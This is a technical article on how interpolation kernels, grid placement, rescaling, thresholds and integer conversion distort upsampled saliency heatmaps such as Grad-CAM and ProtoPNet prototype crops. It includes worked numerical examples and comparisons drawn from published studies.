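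Gaussian upsampling makes the map much less sharp. After bilinear interpolation, a single active cell in this grid makes a spot 16 pixels wide at half its height. The Gaussian makes it at least 75 pixels wide, a third of the image. The grid may also be blurred before upsampling. If one tiny feature drives the score, and the cells around it respond in proportion to the Gaussian, the grid already shows that feature blurred with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. Blurring every cell again adds the variances, so the standard deviation becomes $32\sqrt{2}$, or about 45 pixels, and the spot becomes about 107 pixels wide. The receptive field covers all the places where the evidence could have been, so highlighting all of it recovers some lost attribution but adds a lot of false attribution.

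### Misplaced crops in prototype networks

Placement matters most when the explanation is a small crop. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that stores the features of small parts of its training images as prototypes and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. To show which part matched a prototype, ProtoPNet computes the similarity at every grid cell, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. The user then sees, for instance, the heads of two birds side by side.

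Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that this procedure ignores the network's architecture. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the grid, the software would still draw every cell at its usual place. They instead assign each cell's similarity to the cell's whole receptive field and keep the largest value where fields overlap. To compare the two mappings, they started with an image of random noise and restored the original pixels, those with the highest map values first, until the prototype's similarity score recovered. With VGG-19 cut off after its fourth pooling layer, their mapping needed 21.4% of the pixels, while the original enlargement needed 99.9%. Their mapping needed fewer pixels in all ten networks tested, though the gap was sometimes much smaller (32.0% against 55.5% for VGG-16 after its fifth pooling layer).

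These numbers reflect how far the receptive field extends beyond the drawn spot. They don't measure displacement, because half-pixel upsampling puts VGG's cells in the right place. The test also favours a map that restores a complete receptive field first, and such a map can't locate anything within that field.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) give an example of how misleading the crops can be. They tested ProtoTree, a related classifier that enlarges only the most similar cell, on bird photographs with outlines of the birds. Based on the 2% of pixels with the highest values, 35.4% of the prototypes seemed to show background instead of a bird. With Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, the figure fell to 0.5%.

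They also deleted the highlighted pixels, because a map that favours birds isn't necessarily more accurate. Averaged over deletions of up to 2% of the image, the prototypes kept about 98% of their similarity when the pixels came from the upsampled map and 77% when they came from the PRP map. Upsampling had mostly highlighted pixels that the match did not depend on, and made a model that relied on birds look as if it relied on branches.

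Some of this error may come from the ResNet-50 shift. Two per cent of a 224×224 image is about 1,000 pixels, roughly one 32×32 block. If the network uses PyTorch padding and the software uses half-pixel centres, the block moves 15.5 pixels both horizontally and vertically and shares 27% of its area with a correctly placed block. Since PRP replaces the whole method, we can't tell from the comparison how much correcting the placement alone would have helped. ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive fields but never uses them, as Xu-Darme and colleagues point out.

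Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside ProtoPNet's rectangle, choosing the changes that would most reduce the similarity. The similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and the classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The rectangle also moved, with an average mismatch of 24.0% between the old and new positions (one minus their overlap divided by their combined area). Because the changes were chosen for their effect, ordinary differences outside the rectangle may influence the match less. The researchers then covered random parts of the training images and penalised the model when hiding the area outside the highlighted region changed the similarity map. This training reduced the mismatch to 8.5% and the loss of similarity to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy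 on unaltered images.

The later networks ProtoPool and PIPNet also use upscaling, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025). That paper uses PRP for its own pictures instead, because upscaling assumes that the network preserves spatial information.

### A shift test

You can check the placement in your own software by moving an object a known distance. The following version assumes blocks of 32×32 pixels.

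1. Paste an object that the model recognises, about 32 pixels wide, near the middle of a plain background. Check that the class score is high, and note the object's centre.
2. Make the heatmap with your usual code. Take the pixels above half the maximum and compute their average position, weighted by their values. (The highest point is less useful because it jumps from one cell centre to the next.)
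3. Move the object 16 pixels to the right, half a block, and repeat. Then move it another 16 pixels. Do the same vertically.

If the placement is right, the heatmap's centre is about 16 pixels from its starting point after the first step and 32 after the second, and it stays close to the object's centre. With aligned corners it moves too far, by about 19 and then 37 pixels. With an uncorrected ResNet-50 it moves the right distance but stays about 15 pixels too far right and too far down, so you need to compare positions as well as movements. If the heatmap barely moves after the first step but reaches the right position after the second, the grid is too coarse to show a shift of half a block. This can happen even with perfect placement if the object is much smaller than a block, because it may still be inside the same block after the first step.

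A second check, which works on ordinary photographs, is to compare a photograph's heatmap with the heatmap of its mirror image, flipped back. If every heatmap is shifted 15.5 pixels to the right, flipping one back moves its shift to the left, so the two maps disagree by about 31 pixels. Networks don't treat mirror images exactly alike, so it's best to average the difference over a few dozen photographs before changing the code.

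## Choosing the interpolation kernel

Once the grid is in the right place, the kernel determines what appears between the cell centres. Resizing functions commonly offer four kernels, and all of them use the same recipe. Let $t$ be the distance between a pixel and a cell centre, measured in cells, so that $t = 1$ means 32 pixels when 7 cells cover 224 pixels. The kernel $K$ converts this distance into a weight. A pixel's value is the sum of the cell values, each multiplied by its horizontal and its vertical weight:

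$$\tilde A(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,K(t_i)\,K(t_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the horizontal distance to column $i$ and $t_j$ is the vertical distance to row $j$. Because the map is a sum, every heatmap consists of overlapping copies of one spot, each scaled by its cell's value. You can see that spot by enlarging a grid with a 1 in one cell and zeros elsewhere.

### Four kernels and the marks they leave

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each cell into its block, so $K(t)$ is 1 for $|t| < 1/2$ and 0 beyond. The isolated cell becomes a flat square with hard edges, and a whole map becomes a mosaic. PyTorch uses this method by default, but its default mode reproduces a bug in OpenCV, so it also offers a corrected version called `nearest-exact`. The two modes agree whenever a block is a whole number of pixels wide.

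Bilinear interpolation lets the weight fall in a straight line:

$$K(t) = 1 - |t| \quad \text{for } |t| < 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ beyond}$$

The isolated cell becomes a blurred spot whose contours are diamond-shaped near the peak and bulge outwards at lower values, until the spot fades out at the edge of a square 64 pixels wide.

Keys (1981), in *Cubic Convolution Interpolation for Digital Image Processing*, built the standard bicubic kernel from cubic polynomials. He required a weight of 1 at the cell's own centre, a weight of 0 at every other centre, and a curve without jumps or kinks. These conditions give seven equations for eight unknown coefficients, which leaves one number, $a$, free:

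$$K(t) = \begin{cases} (a+2)|t|^3 - (a+3)|t|^2 + 1 & |t| \le 1 \\ a|t|^3 - 5a|t|^2 + 8a|t| - 4a & 1 < |t| < 2 \\ 0 & |t| \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

Keys chose $a = -0.5$, while ONNX's *Resize* defaults to −0.75. The middle line of the formula equals $a(|t|-1)(2-|t|)^2$, so a negative $a$ makes the weight negative between one and two cells from the centre. The isolated cell becomes a smooth spot with a band of negative values around it.

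Lanczos-3 starts from the ideal kernel of sampling theory, $\mathrm{sinc}(t) = \sin(\pi t)/(\pi t)$, which oscillates forever with shrinking waves. It fades these waves out by multiplying them by a stretched copy of the sinc's central hump:

$$K(t) = \mathrm{sinc}(t)\,\mathrm{sinc}(t/3) \quad \text{for } |t| < 3, \text{ and } 0 \text{ beyond}$$

The isolated cell now has a negative ring and a faint positive ring outside it. The Lanczos weights don't quite add up to 1. Midway between two cells, for example, they total 0.994, so a flat grid would come out with a slight ripple. Getreuer (2011), in *Linear Methods for Image Interpolation*, recommends dividing by the sum of the weights, and the Lanczos numbers below include this correction.

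Along a horizontal line through the centre of the isolated cell, the four kernels give the following values.

```
pixels from the centre      0      8     24     40     56     72     88

nearest-neighbour         1.00   1.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
bilinear                  1.00   0.75   0.25   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
bicubic, a = -0.5         1.00   0.87   0.23  -0.07  -0.02   0.00   0.00
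bicubic, a = -0.75        1.00   0.88   0.26  -0.11  -0.04   0.00   0.00
Lanczos-3                 1.00   0.89   0.27  -0.13  -0.07   0.03   0.01
```

The longer kernels also make each pixel depend on more of the grid. Away from the edges, a pixel takes its value from one cell with nearest-neighbour interpolation, four with bilinear, 16 with bicubic and 36 with Lanczos-3. On a 7×7 grid, 36 cells are almost three quarters of the map.

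Interpolation leaves similar marks on photographs. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, shrank a photograph and enlarged it again with several methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation left a visible grid, bilinear interpolation smoothed too much, and bicubic interpolation produced values that were too high along object boundaries.

### How much mass leaves the block

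With bilinear interpolation, a cell's weight along one axis falls linearly from 1 at its centre to 1/2 at the edge of its block, so it averages 3/4 inside the block. The weight then falls to 0 halfway across the neighbouring block, so each neighbour along that axis receives 1/8 of the mass. In two dimensions, each block's share is the product of its horizontal and vertical shares, so the cell keeps 0.75², or 56%, of its mass and leaks 44% into the surrounding blocks.

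```
 1.6%    9.4%    1.6%
 9.4%   56.3%    9.4%
 1.6%    9.4%    1.6%
```

A cell in the corner of the image leaks less because no mass can cross the image's edge. That is why the top-left cell in the earlier 2×2 example kept 49/64 (77%) of its mass.

The same fractions apply to any row of cells whose neighbouring rows are identical. After bilinear enlargement, the average over a block is 1/8 of the left cell, 6/8 of the block's own cell and 1/8 of the right cell. A row of 0, 8, 0 becomes block averages of 1, 6, 1. If the cells alternate between 8 and 0, the averages alternate between 6 and 2, which halves the contrast. A flat region doesn't change, because each block gains as much from its neighbours as it loses to them.

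Leakage can reverse the ranking of two blocks. In the row 10, 5, 10, 6, 0, the cell with the 5 has two strong neighbours, so its block average rises to 6.25. The cell with the 6 has a zero on one side, so its average falls to 5.75. Anyone who sums the heatmap over each block will then conclude that the less important block mattered more.

Bicubic and Lanczos kernels have less net leakage. An isolated cell keeps 70% of its mass with bicubic at $a = -0.5$, 73% with bicubic at $a = -0.75$ and 75% with Lanczos-3. In these figures, negative values outside the block cancel positive ones. The false attribution α and lost attribution β defined earlier compare magnitudes, so they count both. We assume the truth is 1 throughout the cell's own block and 0 elsewhere, and express the errors as multiples of the cell's mass.

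| Kernel | Mass left in own block | Lost attribution (β) | False attribution (α) | α after setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bicubic, $a=-0.5$ | 70% | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Bicubic, $a=-0.75$ | 73% | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Lanczos-3 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

For bicubic interpolation with $a = -0.75$, the positive weights along one axis add up to 1.125 and the negative ones to −0.125, so the magnitudes total 1.25, or 1.25² = 1.5625 in two dimensions. Subtracting the 0.7252 that stays in the block leaves 0.84 of false attribution. The sharper kernels lose less true attribution but create more false attribution. With Lanczos-3, the false attribution outside the block exceeds the cell's original mass. Setting the negative values to zero helps but doesn't change the order of the kernels.

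This comparison assumes that the true importance has exactly the shape of a block, which favours nearest-neighbour interpolation. If the true importance rose and fell smoothly over several cells, nearest-neighbour interpolation would make the largest errors.

Buono and colleagues measured how much the mass of each block changed on real maps, using ImageNet photographs and VGG16. The mean absolute change was 0.123 for bilinear, 0.865 for bicubic and 0.021 for Lanczos-3. The kernels alone can hardly explain this ranking. For an isolated cell, the changes over all blocks add up to 0.88 for bilinear and about 0.7 for each of the others. Any grid is a sum of waves, and bicubic interpolation weakens every wave in the block averages less than bilinear does. Its root-mean-square change in block mass is therefore smaller for every grid, apart from effects at the image's edges, yet its measured change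 was seven times that of bilinear. A difference in scaling or grid placement between the methods could explain this, so these numbers are a poor guide to choosing a kernel.

### Dips and false peaks

Bicubic and Lanczos-3 interpolation produce ringing, which is a pattern of waves around a sharp change. The negative band around a bicubic spot is deepest 4/3 of a cell (about 43 pixels) from the centre. The formula gives $a \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac49 = 4a/27$ there, which is −0.074 for $a = -0.5$ and −0.111 for $a = -0.75$. Lanczos-3 dips to −0.148 at about 44 pixels, and its outer ring rises to +0.03.

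Bicubic enlargement creates negative attributions even in a Grad-CAM map, in places where the grid had only zeros. In a photograph, the same effect appears as a slight dark halo that can make an edge look crisper, but on a saliency map the ring can look like evidence against the class if the colour scale has a separate colour for negative values.

PyTorch's documentation warns that its bicubic and Lanczos modes can overshoot, and suggests clamping images to the range 0 to 255. On a heatmap with values from 0 to 1, an upper limit of 255 would have no effect. The appropriate limits are the smallest and largest values in the coarse grid, but clamping to them changes only the values outside that range. It can also leave visible artifacts. *Reconstruction Filters in Computer Graphics* (Mitchell and Netravali, 1988) includes a photograph of a statue in which ringing pushed some areas next to edges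 below zero. The software reset them to zero, which left conspicuous black spots at the top of the statue's head.

Overshoot occurs between cells that are both hot. Midway between two neighbours of value 1, each has a bicubic weight of $K(1/2) = (4-a)/8$, so the pixel's value is

$$2 \times \frac{4-a}{8} = 1 - \frac{a}{4}$$

Halfway between two adjacent cells of value 1 surrounded by zeros, bicubic interpolation gives 1.125 for $a = -0.5$ and 1.1875 for $a = -0.75$. In a 2×2 patch of such cells, the overshoot compounds along both axes. The value where the four cells meet is 1.27 or 1.41, and Lanczos-3 reaches 1.50. With 32-pixel cells, the brightest point on the map is then about 23 pixels from the nearest cell centre, although nothing in the low-resolution map distinguishes that point.

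Suppose another cell, far from the patch, has the grid's highest value, 1.3. Bilinear interpolation correctly puts the maximum there, but bicubic interpolation with $a = -0.75$ puts it in the middle of the patch. If the software then rescales the map by its maximum, the false peak also dims everything else.

Bilinear interpolation can't produce such peaks. As Getreuer explains, its weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each pixel's value is a weighted average of the surrounding cells and lies between their minimum and maximum. Nearest-neighbour interpolation can't produce them either, because it only copies values.

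A kernel can be smoother than the bilinear one without having negative weights, but it blurs the map more. The cubic B-spline, a bell-shaped curve made of cubic pieces, has a weight of 2/3 at its own centre and 1/6 at each neighbouring centre. Applied along both axes, it gives an isolated cell of value 1 a peak of 4/9 and keeps 36% of the cell's mass in its block. Some software first adjusts the cell values so that the spline passes through the original values exactly, but this reintroduces negative weights.

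### Bridges between diagonal cells

Two hot cells that touch only at a corner can look like one object.

```
1   0
0   1
```

At the point where the four blocks meet, each cell has a bilinear weight of 1/4, so the pixel's value is 0.5. The map never falls below that along the line between the two hot centres, so the viewer sees a continuous diagonal band. The band could come from a single slanted object, such as a branch, or from two unrelated features with nothing between them. Swapping the ones and zeros gives the same value in the middle, because bilinear interpolation averages the four cells there.

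The sharper kernels make the bridge stronger. Its lowest value is 0.63 for bicubic interpolation with $a = -0.5$, 0.71 with $a = -0.75$ and 0.75 with Lanczos-3. Nearest-neighbour interpolation creates no bridge, and the two squares meet only at a corner. In this case the blocky picture makes the uncertainty easier to notice, because a viewer can see that only two cells were active.

### Why smooth kernels suit photographs

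The smooth kernels come from a theory about recovering a continuous signal from regularly spaced samples. Mitchell and Netravali summarise its central result, the sampling theorem. If the signal contains no waves with fewer than two samples per cycle, the sinc kernel recovers it exactly from the samples. Photographs come fairly close to this condition in smooth areas, and a camera's optics blur the finest detail before the sensor records it.

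Keys chose $a$ by assuming that the original function is smooth, with at least three continuous derivatives. Keys then compared the interpolated curve with the function's Taylor series, which describes the function near a point by its slope, curvature and so on. The two agree up to the curvature only when $a = -0.5$. The error then shrinks with the cube of the distance between samples, so halving the distance divides the error by about eight, compared with four for linear interpolation and two for nearest-neighbour interpolation. For any other value of $a$, including −0.75, the error is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to the distance, as with nearest-neighbour interpolation.

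This also explains why overshoot is useful in a photograph. If a row of brightness samples with the values 0, 1, 1, 0 comes from a highlight shaped like a parabola, the peak lies between the two middle samples and has a height of 1.125. Keys's kernel gives exactly this height, whereas bilinear interpolation gives a flat top at 1. The kernel's negative weights let it use the outer samples to estimate how the curve rises between the middle ones.

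A row of attributions with the values 0, 1, 1, 0 gives no reason to expect a peak in the middle. The zeros may have been negative before ReLU, and the ones may belong to two different features. The cells are also not point samples of a finer saliency map. If a cell's value stands for the average importance of its block, the enlarged map should have that average over the block. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels instead match the value at the cell's centre, which generally gives a different average. A user also cannot reduce the error by sampling more closely, because the network fixes the grid spacing.

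Getreuer enlarged two images fourfold to test how much the advantage of the better kernels depends on the smoothness of the image. One image was a smooth pattern of rings, and the other was smooth except for sharp edges. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

| Kernel | Smooth image | Image with sharp edges |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Bilinear | 47.2 | 25.6 |
| Bicubic, $a=-0.5$ | 39.0 | 24.5 |
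| Lanczos-3 | 33.8 | 24.8 |
| Sinc | 27.2 | 26.3 |

On the smooth image, the error falls steadily as the kernels approach the ideal sinc. On the image with edges, the errors of all the kernels except nearest-neighbour are within two points of each other, and the sinc does worse than bilinear interpolation. Getreuer gives the boundary between a patient's body and the surrounding air in a CT scan as an example of an edge that no sum of waves of limited frequency can reproduce. Importance may change as abruptly between neighbouring image regions, for instance where a model uses a metal token and ignores the lung next to it.

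The standards for judging photographs also differ from those for explanations. Mitchell and Netravali chose their preferred cubic kernel after nine experts had classified more than 500 enlarged images as ringing, blurred, showing the grid or satisfactory. They thought it almost certainly impossible to design one kernel perfect for every purpose, and noted that moderate ringing can improve an image's appearance. A pleasing appearance is a reasonable goal for a photograph, but in a heatmap it can hide how little information the low-resolution grid contains.

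### Where aliasing comes from

Aliasing occurs when a pattern too fine for the samples appears in them as a coarser one. In a saliency map, this happens when the network produces the grid, before any kernel enlarges it. Buono and colleagues list aliasing among the damage that interpolation does to saliency maps, but the effect they describe, the smoothing of boundaries that should be sharp, is better called blur.

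Suppose the true importance forms vertical stripes 40 pixels apart, with values from 0 to 1, and each cell records the value at its centre. The cells are 32 pixels apart, so the pattern advances 0.8 of a cycle from one cell to the next. If the first cell falls on a peak, the grid contains these numbers.

```
cell       0      1      2      3      4      5      6
value    1.00   0.65   0.10   0.10   0.65   1.00   0.65
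```

Stripes 160 pixels apart, which advance by 0.2 of a cycle per cell, produce the same seven values as stripes 40 pixels apart. Interpolating with any kernel will therefore show the 40-pixel stripes at four times their true spacing, and a smooth kernel will make the false stripes look more convincing. On this grid, any stripes less than 64 pixels apart produce the same values as some more widely spaced stripes.

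The usual remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. If each cell recorded the average over its block, the false stripes would keep only about 23% of their strength. A network's wide receptive fields also blur the input, but its layers add new sharp changes through ReLU and pooling. Agnihotri and colleagues cite earlier work in which aliasing from downsampling made classifiers' predictions less stable.

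Enlargement has a related fault, which Mitchell and Netravali call postaliasing to distinguish it from the prealiasing that happens during sampling. Inserting pixels between samples creates copies of the original waves at finer scales, and the kernel should remove them. Nearest-neighbour interpolation removes them poorly, leaving a staircase of block edges. Bilinear interpolation removes them better, leaving mainly creases along the lines through the cell centres.

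Mitchell and Netravali demonstrated the difference with a pattern of rings that became finer towards one side. When they sampled it at 128×128 points and enlarged it to 512×512, both steps produced false rings. A much longer kernel, 30 samples wide, almost eliminated the rings from enlargement but had no effect on those from sampling. Likewise, a better kernel can remove traces of a heatmap's grid structure but can't correct the values in the grid.

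### The case for smoothness

The block edges produced by nearest-neighbour enlargement are also artefacts. They are the strongest lines in the heatmap, and they lie at multiples of 32 pixels regardless of where the objects in the photograph are. If one runs close to the edge of an animal, the model can appear to have found the animal's outline. Bilinear interpolation removes these lines, which makes this misreading less likely.

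A viewer can also read a soft blob as a sign that the position is uncertain. This is reasonable because a cell's receptive field extends beyond its block, so the evidence may lie outside the square that nearest-neighbour interpolation draws. But the width of a bilinear blob depends only on the grid spacing. For a 7×7 grid on a 224-pixel image, the blob is 64 pixels wide whether the network's receptive fields are narrow or cover the whole image. The bright peak at the cell's centre also suggests a more precise location than the grid provides. To express uncertainty properly, the width would have to come from a measurement of the network, as in the Gaussian upsampling of Kim and colleagues.

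Experiments on enlarging feature maps support smooth interpolation more directly. *NAF* (2025) compares ways of enlarging coarse features for dividing images into labelled regions. Averaged over eight results, bilinear interpolation scored 4.13 points higher than nearest-neighbour on overlap with the correct regions, and bicubic scored 3.07 points higher than nearest-neighbour. In *AnchorUp* (2026), Horikawa, Toida and colleagues observe that bilinear interpolation already reproduces the smooth parts of a high-resolution feature map, and that it performs about as well as several trained upsamplers on recent benchmarks. They therefore keep the interpolated map and train a network to predict only the corrections, mostly to edges and fine details.

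These results show that smoothness is often a good assumption about features. They apply only partly to saliency maps, because a system that labels regions can learn to compensate for blur in its input, whereas a person looking at a heatmap has no correct answers to learn from.

The best evidence on saliency maps themselves comes from Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 square, 448 pixels wide, and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. A uniform map would score 25%. They then blurred maps from two full-resolution methods, input times gradient and integrated gradients. Input times gradient multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real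 one before multiplying.

On VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, blurring improved both integrated gradients and input times gradient, and wider blurs helped more. With the widest blur, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, integrated gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at its usual final layer. On ResNet18, blurring improved only integrated gradients. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside the network and can change the signs of individual contributions. When they added it to VGG11, blurring no longer helped input times gradient there either.

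Blurring improves raw gradient maps by averaging neighbouring positive and negative values, which cancel and leave the overall tendency of each region. A 7×7 grid has much less of this pixel-level noise, so the result doesn't imply that further smoothing will improve it. The test also penalised blur only lightly, because the correct region was 224 pixels wide and attribution could move a long way without leaving it.

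Rao and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which the score for one photograph could not depend on the other three. There, the blur slightly lowered the scores because it carried attribution across the borders between photographs. The unblurred gradient methods scored nearly perfectly, and the researchers blamed bilinear upsampling for the small losses at deeper layers. So smoothing helped when the original map was noisy but did some harm when the map was already accurate and its borders mattered.

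### Which kernel to use

For most heatmaps, bilinear interpolation is best for display and nearest-neighbour interpolation is best for checking the result. The bilinear map is easier to compare with the photograph, while the nearest-neighbour map draws each cell as a block, so readers can see how many cells support each shape. If a feature such as a diagonal bridge appears only in the bilinear map, the original grid doesn't show that it exists. When comparing the importance of two regions, summing values from the nearest-neighbour map is safer, because bilinear interpolation spreads values across region boundaries and can change which region ranks higher.

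Bicubic and Lanczos kernels offer little benefit here. Their advantages depend on a smooth original that was sampled finely enough, and there is rarely reason to assume that a small grid of attributions came from one. To reproduce a published bicubic map, you need to know which value of $a$ the software used, since the height of a false peak depends on it.

| Kernel | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
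| Nearest-neighbour | Keeps each cell's mass in its block; adds no new values or bridges; shows the resolution of the grid | Draws hard edges unrelated to the image; makes large errors if the true importance varies smoothly |
| Bilinear | Removes the hard edges; never exceeds the range of the grid; performs well on smooth features | Leaks 44% of an isolated cell's mass; can reverse the order of blocks; joins diagonal cells at half their height |
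| Bicubic | Follows smooth curves closely with $a=-0.5$; keeps 70–73% of an isolated cell's net mass in its block | Adds negative rings of −0.07 to −0.11; raises a 2×2 patch to 1.27–1.41; strengthens diagonal bridges |
| Lanczos-3 | Comes closest to the ideal kernel on smooth, well-sampled images; keeps 75% of the net mass | Dips to −0.15; raises a 2×2 patch to 1.50; lets cells almost 100 pixels away affect a pixel; needs corrected weights |

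## Rescaling, thresholding and colouring the enlarged map

Before displaying an enlarged map, software usually rescales its values, may outline everything above a threshold, and converts the values to colours. These steps can turn a modest error from the interpolation kernel into an obvious ring, outline or missing spot.

### Rescaling by the extreme values

The usual rescaling sets the scale for every pixel from only the smallest and largest values. For example, a grid of zeros might contain a 2×2 patch of ones and, well away from it, a single 1. Bicubic interpolation with $a=-0.75$ overshoots to 1.41 in the middle of the patch, and dividing by this maximum leaves the isolated cell at 1/1.41 = 0.71. On a rainbow scale the patch turns dark red and the isolated cell orange, although both had the same importance in the original grid.

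Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, takes the highest attributions that together make up 2% of the total and shows them all at full strength, rather than dividing by a single pixel's value. This protects a map from a single outlying pixel but does little about an overshoot, which spreads over many pixels. In the example, the isolated cell would only rise from 0.71 to 0.72.

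Subtracting the minimum can do more damage. When bicubic interpolation enlarges a 7×7 grid of zeros with a single 1 at its centre, it produces a ring around the peak that dips to −0.111. Rescaling maps this minimum to 0, which raises the background from 0 to 0.111/1.111 = 0.10. This small increase matters because the background covers most of the map. Measured in cells of the original grid, the mass is 1 before the shift. Adding 0.111 everywhere adds 49 × 0.111 = 5.4, so about 84% of the mass in the rescaled map comes from the shift. Setting negative values to zero before rescaling prevents this.

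With bilinear interpolation, rescaling before or after enlarging makes little difference, because the enlarged map stays within the grid's range of values. The order matters with a bicubic kernel, which can overshoot that range. Rescaling the grid first leaves the overshoot above 1, while rescaling afterwards brings it down to 1 and dims the rest of the map.

Rescaling also hides how large the original values were. A grid whose values all lie between 0.98 and 1.00 produces a map that runs from blue to red, just like a grid that runs from 0 to 1. In a GitHub discussion (andreimargeloiu, 2020), a contributor explained that Captum left maps with tiny values unscaled because rescaling could magnify noise or rounding errors into visible artefacts. Captum now gives a warning if the divisor is below 0.00001, but still divides by it.

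The widely used package pytorch-grad-cam has a weaker safeguard. It adds 10⁻⁷ to the divisor, which would keep a nearly blank map nearly blank after one rescaling, but the package rescales twice. If the grid runs from 0 to 10⁻⁹, the first pass raises the maximum to about 0.01 and the second raises it to 1. Using the same fixed limits for every map is better for comparing different photographs. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the attribution library Zennit, explains how to set these limits with the options `vmin` and `vmax`, which replace each map's own minimum and maximum.

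Domeniconi and colleagues built a deliberately useless map that shows how much two pixels can matter. Every pixel is 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1. Those two pixels already span the full range, so rescaling leaves the rest at 0.5. This map scored about as well as real saliency maps on the Average Drop test.

### Outlining a region with a threshold

People often reduce a heatmap to an outline or a box by keeping only the pixels above some fraction of the peak. The original CAM paper used 20% of the peak to locate objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% for Grad-CAM. The area inside the outline depends on both the model and the interpolation kernel.

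For an isolated cell of value 1 under bilinear interpolation, the value at horizontal distance $u$ and vertical distance $v$ from the centre, both measured in cells, is $(1-u)(1-v)$. In one quadrant, write $p = 1-u$ and $q = 1-v$. The pixels above the threshold $t$ are those with $pq \ge t$, and for each $p$ between $t$ and 1, $q$ can range from $t/p$ to 1. Adding up these lengths and multiplying by four quadrants gives the area in cells:

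$$4\int_t^1\Big(1-\frac{t}{p}\Big)\,dp = 4\,[(1-t) + t\ln t]$$

The outline reaches $1-t$ cells from the centre in each direction, so the box around it is $2(1-t)$ cells wide. With blocks of 32×32 pixels, this gives the following results.

```
threshold     area in cells     area in pixels     width of box

  0.15            2.26               2,316           54 pixels
  0.20            1.91               1,958           51 pixels
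  0.50            0.61                 628           32 pixels
  0.70            0.20                 206           19 pixels
```

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the area is one cell at every threshold. The bilinear area matches it only at a threshold of about 0.38. At the common threshold of 0.2, the bilinear area is nearly twice as large, and all of the extra area is leakage.

This affects published scores as well as pictures. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of mid- to high-attribution pixels that fell inside boxes people had drawn around seals. HiResCAM scored 59% and LIME 49%. If a seal's box coincided exactly with the block of one isolated cell, a bilinear map would score 100% with a threshold of 0.5 but 1/1.91 = 52% with a threshold of 0.2. A second measure, how often the highest pixel fell inside the box, needs no threshold. It reversed the ranking, with 92% for LIME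 and 70% for HiResCAM. The two measures differ in other ways too, so the threshold may not be the reason for the reversal.

Thresholds can also join objects. In a bilinear map, any threshold under 0.5 puts a single outline around two equally hot cells joined by a diagonal bridge. If the software has rescaled a bicubic map so that its negative minimum becomes 0, a cut at 20% of the rescaled range falls at 0.2 × 1.111 − 0.111 = 0.11, which is 11% of the isolated cell's value rather than 20%.

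Keeping a fixed share of the pixels, as ProtoPNet does with its top 5%, makes the outlined area independent of the interpolation kernel. But on a 224×224 image the outline always contains about 2,500 pixels, whether the importance lies in one cell or in twenty. A simpler solution is to apply the threshold to the coarse grid and outline the pixel blocks of the cells that pass it.

### Removing negative values before or after enlarging

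The enlarged map depends on whether software sets Grad-CAM's negative values to zero before or after upsampling. For example, a cell of 8 may sit beside a cell of −8, with identical rows above and below. Midway between their centres, bilinear interpolation gives 0 if the −8 is still in the grid and 4 if a zero has already replaced it.

If the aim is to show positive importance only, the correct picture has 8 throughout the first block and 0 throughout the second. A full block of eights is counted here as a mass of 8. On the side where the cells meet, removing the negatives before interpolation loses 1 unit of true attribution from the positive block and adds 1 unit of false attribution to its neighbour. Removing them afterwards loses 2 units and adds none, so the total error is the same. Because bilinear weights are never negative, removing negatives first never gives a lower value at any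 pixel than removing them afterwards.

Setting negatives to zero only after bicubic enlargement creates false attribution. The interpolation produces a positive ring around a negative cell, and the software would keep this ring as evidence for the class. Around an isolated cell of −8, the ring reaches 8 × 0.111 = 0.89. Setting negatives to zero only before enlargement avoids this ring but leaves negative rings around positive cells. Setting them to zero both before and after enlargement is therefore safest.

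A third option is to keep the negative values but plot their absolute values. Captum does this by default, so strong evidence against a class looks the same as strong evidence for it. The user can avoid this by setting `relu_attributions=True`, which stops Captum returning Grad-CAM's negative values, or by changing the plotting function's default.

### Converting to 8-bit integers

Many colouring functions expect whole numbers from 0 to 255, so programs often multiply the map by 255 and convert it to 8-bit integers without first limiting its range. Values below 0 or above 255 can then wrap around. The bottom of a bicubic ring becomes −0.111 × 255 = −28, which wraps to 256 − 28 = 228 and appears as a red frame around the evidence. The peak of a 2×2 patch becomes 1.41 × 255 = 359, which wraps to 359 − 256 = 103 and appears as a turquoise spot in the middle of the evidence. The result of converting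 negative numbers also varies between processors, so the same script may draw the red frame on one computer and not on another.

TensorNet, a deep-learning toolkit, and pytorch-grad-cam both convert maps this way. The conversion is safe for values between 0 and 1, and bilinear interpolation keeps them in that range. The problem appears when someone switches to a bicubic kernel without clipping the values.

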